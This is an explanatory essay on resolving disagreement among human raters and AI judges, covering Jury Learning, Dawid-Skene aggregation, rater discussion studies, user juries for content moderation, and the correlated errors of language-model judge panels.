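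Asking raters for their reasons can help with disagreements that repeated ratings can't settle. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI Safety Testing* (2026) reports interviews with expert raters about the points on which they had disagreed most, held to find out whether they had made errors or were working from different professional frameworks. An expert who misread an answer can correct the rating. If two experts understood the answer and still disagree about what is safe for a patient, the developer has to choose one standard or record both.

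## Labelling systems modelled on juries

Even a developer who records both experts' views needs the finished system to give one answer. With ordinary training, a filter for abusive comments that learns from majority labels will follow whichever group supplied most of the raters, without anyone having to decide that it should. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) proposed that the developer make that decision openly by choosing a jury.

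### A jury of predicted votes

Gordon and colleagues used a public dataset of 107,620 social media comments. Five people had rated each comment from 0 (not toxic) to 4 (extremely toxic). The 17,280 raters had also given their race, gender, politics and other details. If a rating of 1 or more counts as "toxic", raters disagreed about the same comment 35.9% of the time. Jury Learning then has four steps:

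1. A model learns to predict how each rater would score a comment that nobody has rated. Like a system that recommends films, it combines the content of the item with the person's past ratings and the groups they belong to.
2. The developer describes who should fill each seat on a jury, usually of twelve. Four seats might go to Black women, for example.
3. The program picks raters at random who fit the descriptions, predicts their scores and averages them. It does this for 100 juries.
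4. The median of the 100 averages is the verdict. The developer can also see how many of the juries would have decided differently.

The composition can change with the comment, so a developer could reserve six seats for women whenever a comment mentions #MeToo.

These jurors never see or discuss the comment. Drawing so many juries also removes most of the luck in who gets picked, so the result is close to an opinion poll in which the developer decides how much each group counts. In a US court, by contrast, lawyers for both sides can argue over who sits on the jury.

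The model's predictions were much closer to individual raters' scores than those of a standard classifier, which gives everyone the same prediction:

| Information the model uses | Average error (0–4 scale) |
|---|---|
| Comment only | 0.90 |
| Comment and rater's groups | 0.81 |
| Comment, groups and individual rater | 0.61 |

The standard classifier's error was largest for Black raters, at 1.12, and Jury Learning reduced it to 0.65. An error of 0.61 is still large when the line between "toxic" and "not toxic" is at 1, so Jury Learning will predict many single votes wrongly. It predicts average ratings more accurately than single votes. For 550 comments that ten people had rated, its error was 0.27, compared with 0.41 for the standard classifier.

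### The juries moderators chose

Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators of online communities, mostly on Discord and Reddit, to compose a jury for an imaginary platform, and analysed 16 of the juries. In the original dataset, 74% of raters were White. The share of non-White people was 2.9 times as high in the moderators' juries as in the dataset, and the share of non-binary people was 31.5 times as high. Thirteen moderators said they wanted diversity or equal representation, and ten prioritised groups that the sample comments had targeted.

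On average, the moderators' juries reversed the standard classifier's decision on 13.6% of comments. Raters disagreed 46.4% of the time on these comments, compared with 37.2% on the others. The 13.6% reflects both the moderators' choices and Jury Learning's better predictions of ratings. A fairer comparison would be with a Jury Learning panel that had the same mix of people as the original dataset. The researchers calculated the verdicts after the study, so the moderators never said whether they preferred them.

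### Stereotyped votes

The main risk is that the model will assign a juror the opinion it predicts for a typical member of their group. Most raters had scored only about 20 comments. If none of those resembles the new comment, the model has to rely on other people's ratings. On a jury with four seats for Black women, all four could then get the same prediction of what Black women typically think.

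Gordon and colleagues modelled individuals to reduce this risk, and more than two-thirds of the improvement over the standard classifier (0.20 of 0.29) came from information about the individual. Some of that gain may only reflect how strict each person is. Gordon and colleagues cite earlier work in which adjusting for each rater's general strictness made predictions far more accurate. A model could predict that a woman rates harshly without predicting which comments she, unlike other women, would object to. Comparing Jury Learning with a model given only each rater's groups and strictness would show how much more Jury Learning had learned about individuals.

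The system shows the developer where each juror falls within their group and rejects a seat if too few raters match its description. These safeguards are useful, especially because demographic traits explain only a little of the variation in harm ratings, but they can't reveal a wrong prediction. To check the predictions, the developer would have to ask some of the real raters about new comments and compare their answers with the predicted votes.

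### How Dawid-Skene treats a minority

The best-known method for combining crowd labels makes nearly the opposite assumption about disagreement. Dawid and Skene published it in 1979 to estimate patients' true answers from inconsistent records. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) calls it a "workhorse" of crowdsourcing and gives its key assumption, that every item has one true label and that raters answer independently given this label. A table for each rater, which *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) calls a confusion matrix, gives the probability of each answer for each true label.

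Nobody knows the true labels or the error rates, so the method estimates both. For yes-or-no labels, *SkillAggregation* (2024) describes a calculation with two steps. The first uses the current error rates to estimate the probability that each item is a "yes". The second uses those probabilities to update the error rates. The steps repeat until the numbers stop changing. This works well against carelessness, because someone who clicks at random will soon have almost no influence.

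Suppose ten people label 100 comments. They all call 20 open insults toxic and 60 other comments harmless. The remaining 20 comments contain a coded slur, and three of the people always call these comments toxic while the other seven always call them harmless.

If Dawid-Skene starts from the majority vote, it initially labels 20 comments toxic and 80 harmless. Judged by those labels, the seven raters made no mistakes, while the other three wrongly flagged 20 of the 80 harmless comments, an error rate of 25%. When the method recalculates the labels, it treats the seven's error rate as zero and so gives the coded comments no chance of being toxic. Further rounds don't change this result. With real raters, who sometimes make mistakes, the probability would be slightly above zero. The three raters are outvoted on the coded comments, and their flags also count for less on other comments.

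The three raters' votes suggest that their errors are not independent. If each had an independent 25% chance of flagging a harmless comment, all three would flag the same one 1.6% of the time, or about once in 80 comments, but they did so 20 times. The method still assumes independent errors, so it treats the raters' shared view as repeated coincidence.

Jury Learning keeps the three raters as a group. Suppose it predicts all ten raters' labels perfectly and the developer wants a five-person jury that decides by majority vote. If the program picks jurors at random from the ten, all three will sit on 8% of juries, and only those juries will call a coded comment toxic. If the developer reserves three seats for them, every jury will call it toxic by 3 votes to 2.

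Which method gives the better label depends on why the three raters disagree with the others. If they belong to the group the slur targets and understand it, Dawid-Skene has assigned near certainty to a label the others chose because they didn't know the slur. If the three misread an innocent word, Jury Learning would preserve their mistake. The votes are the same in both cases, so the developer would have to ask the raters for their reasons.

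### Letting raters discuss

In *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement*, Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues (2018) had raters explain their reasons to one another. They recruited 316 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk for two tasks: deciding whether a product review was sarcastic, and deciding whether a sentence stated that a person had lived or died in a place. People first labelled items alone. The researchers then formed groups of three in which one person disagreed with the other two. The groups discussed the item in two rounds of text chat, and each member privately chose a final label or "irresolvable". A dispute counted as resolved only if everyone chose the same label.

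Schaekermann and colleagues don't report the overall share of disputes that groups resolved. Of 136 groups that started with a 2–1 split, about half ended up unanimously agreeing with the original majority. The rest stayed divided or came round to the dissenter's view. The researchers take this even split as evidence that people weren't just following the majority. That would be more convincing if they had reported how often groups adopted the dissenter's view, since groups that stayed divided don't show that a lone dissenter can persuade anyone.

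Groups were less likely to resolve a dispute when members blamed it on a fuzzy definition, contradictory evidence or the case being subjective. The researchers estimated that the odds of resolving a dispute were about a ninth as high when everyone in the group called the case subjective as when nobody did. But people gave these reasons after the discussion, so some may have called a case subjective because they had failed to agree. Disputes about sarcasm were no harder to resolve than disputes about the more factual question.

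Discussion improved accuracy on 25 sentences with known answers. People who only reconsidered their answers, or who saw others' votes without discussing them, did not improve. These comparison groups had only 24 and 26 people. The researchers also left out answers that people had changed to "irresolvable", which may have removed the hardest cases and exaggerated the improvement.

The process was expensive. The first stage, in which people labelled ten items alone, took about 15 minutes and paid $1. Completing all four stages took about an hour and paid $6, plus bonuses for groups that agreed. The bonuses also gave people a reason to agree. So many people dropped out that the researchers couldn't use 110 of the 418 groups.

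Discussion can help a great deal when a puzzle has a definite answer. In *Cicero* (2018), crowd workers trained to argue about specific points over several turns raised their accuracy on a word-association game from 66.7% to 98.8%. People can settle such a puzzle by checking each other's arguments, which is much harder when they disagree about what is offensive.

*Judgment Sieve* (2023) proposes selecting items on which people really disagree and asking the group to write a guideline for similar cases, instead of just labelling each item. This spreads the effort of each discussion over many items, but it also gives a few people's compromise much more influence.

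Discussion could also make labels less repeatable, since mock juries often set higher punitive damages than their members had favoured beforehand. *Can Online Juries Make Consistent, Repeatable Decisions?* tested this by reuniting the same groups under new pseudonyms, so that members didn't realise they had met before. On similar cases, the groups were as consistent as individuals, partly because discussion hardened the initial majority's opinion. A group can therefore be consistent because its dissenters keep giving way.

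### Juries of users

Some platforms ask juries to decide real disputes. *Crowd-judging*, by Kwan, Yang and Zhang, studies cases from the Chinese shopping site Taobao, where users vote on disputes between buyers and sellers and the majority decides. Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site, set up a similar tribunal for content moderation in 2019.

Fan and Zhang (2020) tested "digital juries" for moderation with 82 people in groups of six. In one version, jurors voted without seeing one another's votes. In another, they first talked in a chatroom for at least four minutes. Participants compared both with a platform that announced its own decision and gave a reason. They rated the juries as more legitimate, trustworthy, equal, fair and caring, but not more effective. More than half (55%) liked the platform's own decision least. Participants disagreed about whether a jury's decision should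 be binding or only advice.

These ratings come from people who had just taken part in a jury, and they don't show that juries made better decisions. Martel, Berinsky and colleagues (2025), in *Perceived legitimacy of layperson and expert content moderators*, asked 3,000 Americans about hypothetical panels that would decide whether content was harmfully misleading. Respondents considered experts more legitimate than ordinary lay juries. They considered lay juries more legitimate when the juries were larger, had to know something about the news or could discuss the content.

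### Panels of language models

Developers who use language models as judges sometimes combine several into a panel, which helps only if the members make different mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, use a standard formula to convert a panel of *n* judges into an equivalent number of independent ones, where ρ is the average correlation between two judges' errors:

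**effective number of judges = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)**

Their main panel had ten judges, made by giving five small models two prompts each. The correlation was 0.21, so the ten judges were worth about 3.5. They also compared several panels on 400 pairs of answers with known winners:

| Panel | Average accuracy of one judge | ρ | Effective number | Accuracy of majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
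| 5 small open models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| 6 leading models | 89% | 0.44 | 1.9 | 90.0% |
| The 6 leading and 5 small models | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The three leading models came from different companies, yet they all made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Errors were about as correlated between models from different companies as between models from the same company. Still, the three were more accurate together than the mixed panel, which had a much higher effective number, meaning that its judges' errors were less alike. A panel of poor judges can also have a high effective number.

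The same three models matched a safety dataset's labels 71% of the time on average, but their majority vote matched them only 68% of the time. If the models share a reasonable view of safety that the labellers didn't hold, the resulting mismatches will look the same as shared errors.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found even less independence among nine models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and the majority view of 100 people counted as correct. The panel was equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, but if their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. When all nine gave the same answer, it was wrong 9.1% of the time.

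Kohli estimates that panels of ten people were equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent judges across three datasets, about twice the figure for the models. However, the comparison favours people because the human majority defines the correct answer, so a mistake that most people make counts as correct rather than as a shared error.

Dawid-Skene doesn't solve the problem, since it also assumes independent errors. In Kohli's tests, it raised the panel's accuracy from 88.7% to 89.5% on one dataset but lowered it from 72.0% to 70.7% on another. The most accurate single model roughly matched or beat the whole panel on every dataset, though a developer needs trusted answers to identify that model. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) likewise found no panel that clearly beat its best single judge on any of seven sets of ratings.

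Adding copies of the same model to a jury helps least. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), error correlations in juries made up only of Qwen3 judges were at least 0.94 on one test, so ten votes provide barely more information than one. Errors were still correlated in juries that mixed model families.

Choosing a jury's models more carefully may help. *Safer or Luckier?* (2025) combined models with opposite biases so that the biases would partly cancel out, but superficial wording still affected the juries' safety verdicts. *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025) predicted how reliable each model would be on each item and used the predictions to pick a new jury every time. These juries matched human experts better than single judges or fixed juries did, but only some of what the predictors had learned carried over to new subjects.

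*JuryProbe* (2026) looks for cases in which a panel's agreement is poor evidence. When a panel accepts a factual claim of a kind that its members tend to get wrong together, the system checks the claim against outside sources. A developer can't do this for a comment that ten models label harmless but the people it targets consider abusive, because no reference work records the answer. The closest thing to an outside check is to ask those people.
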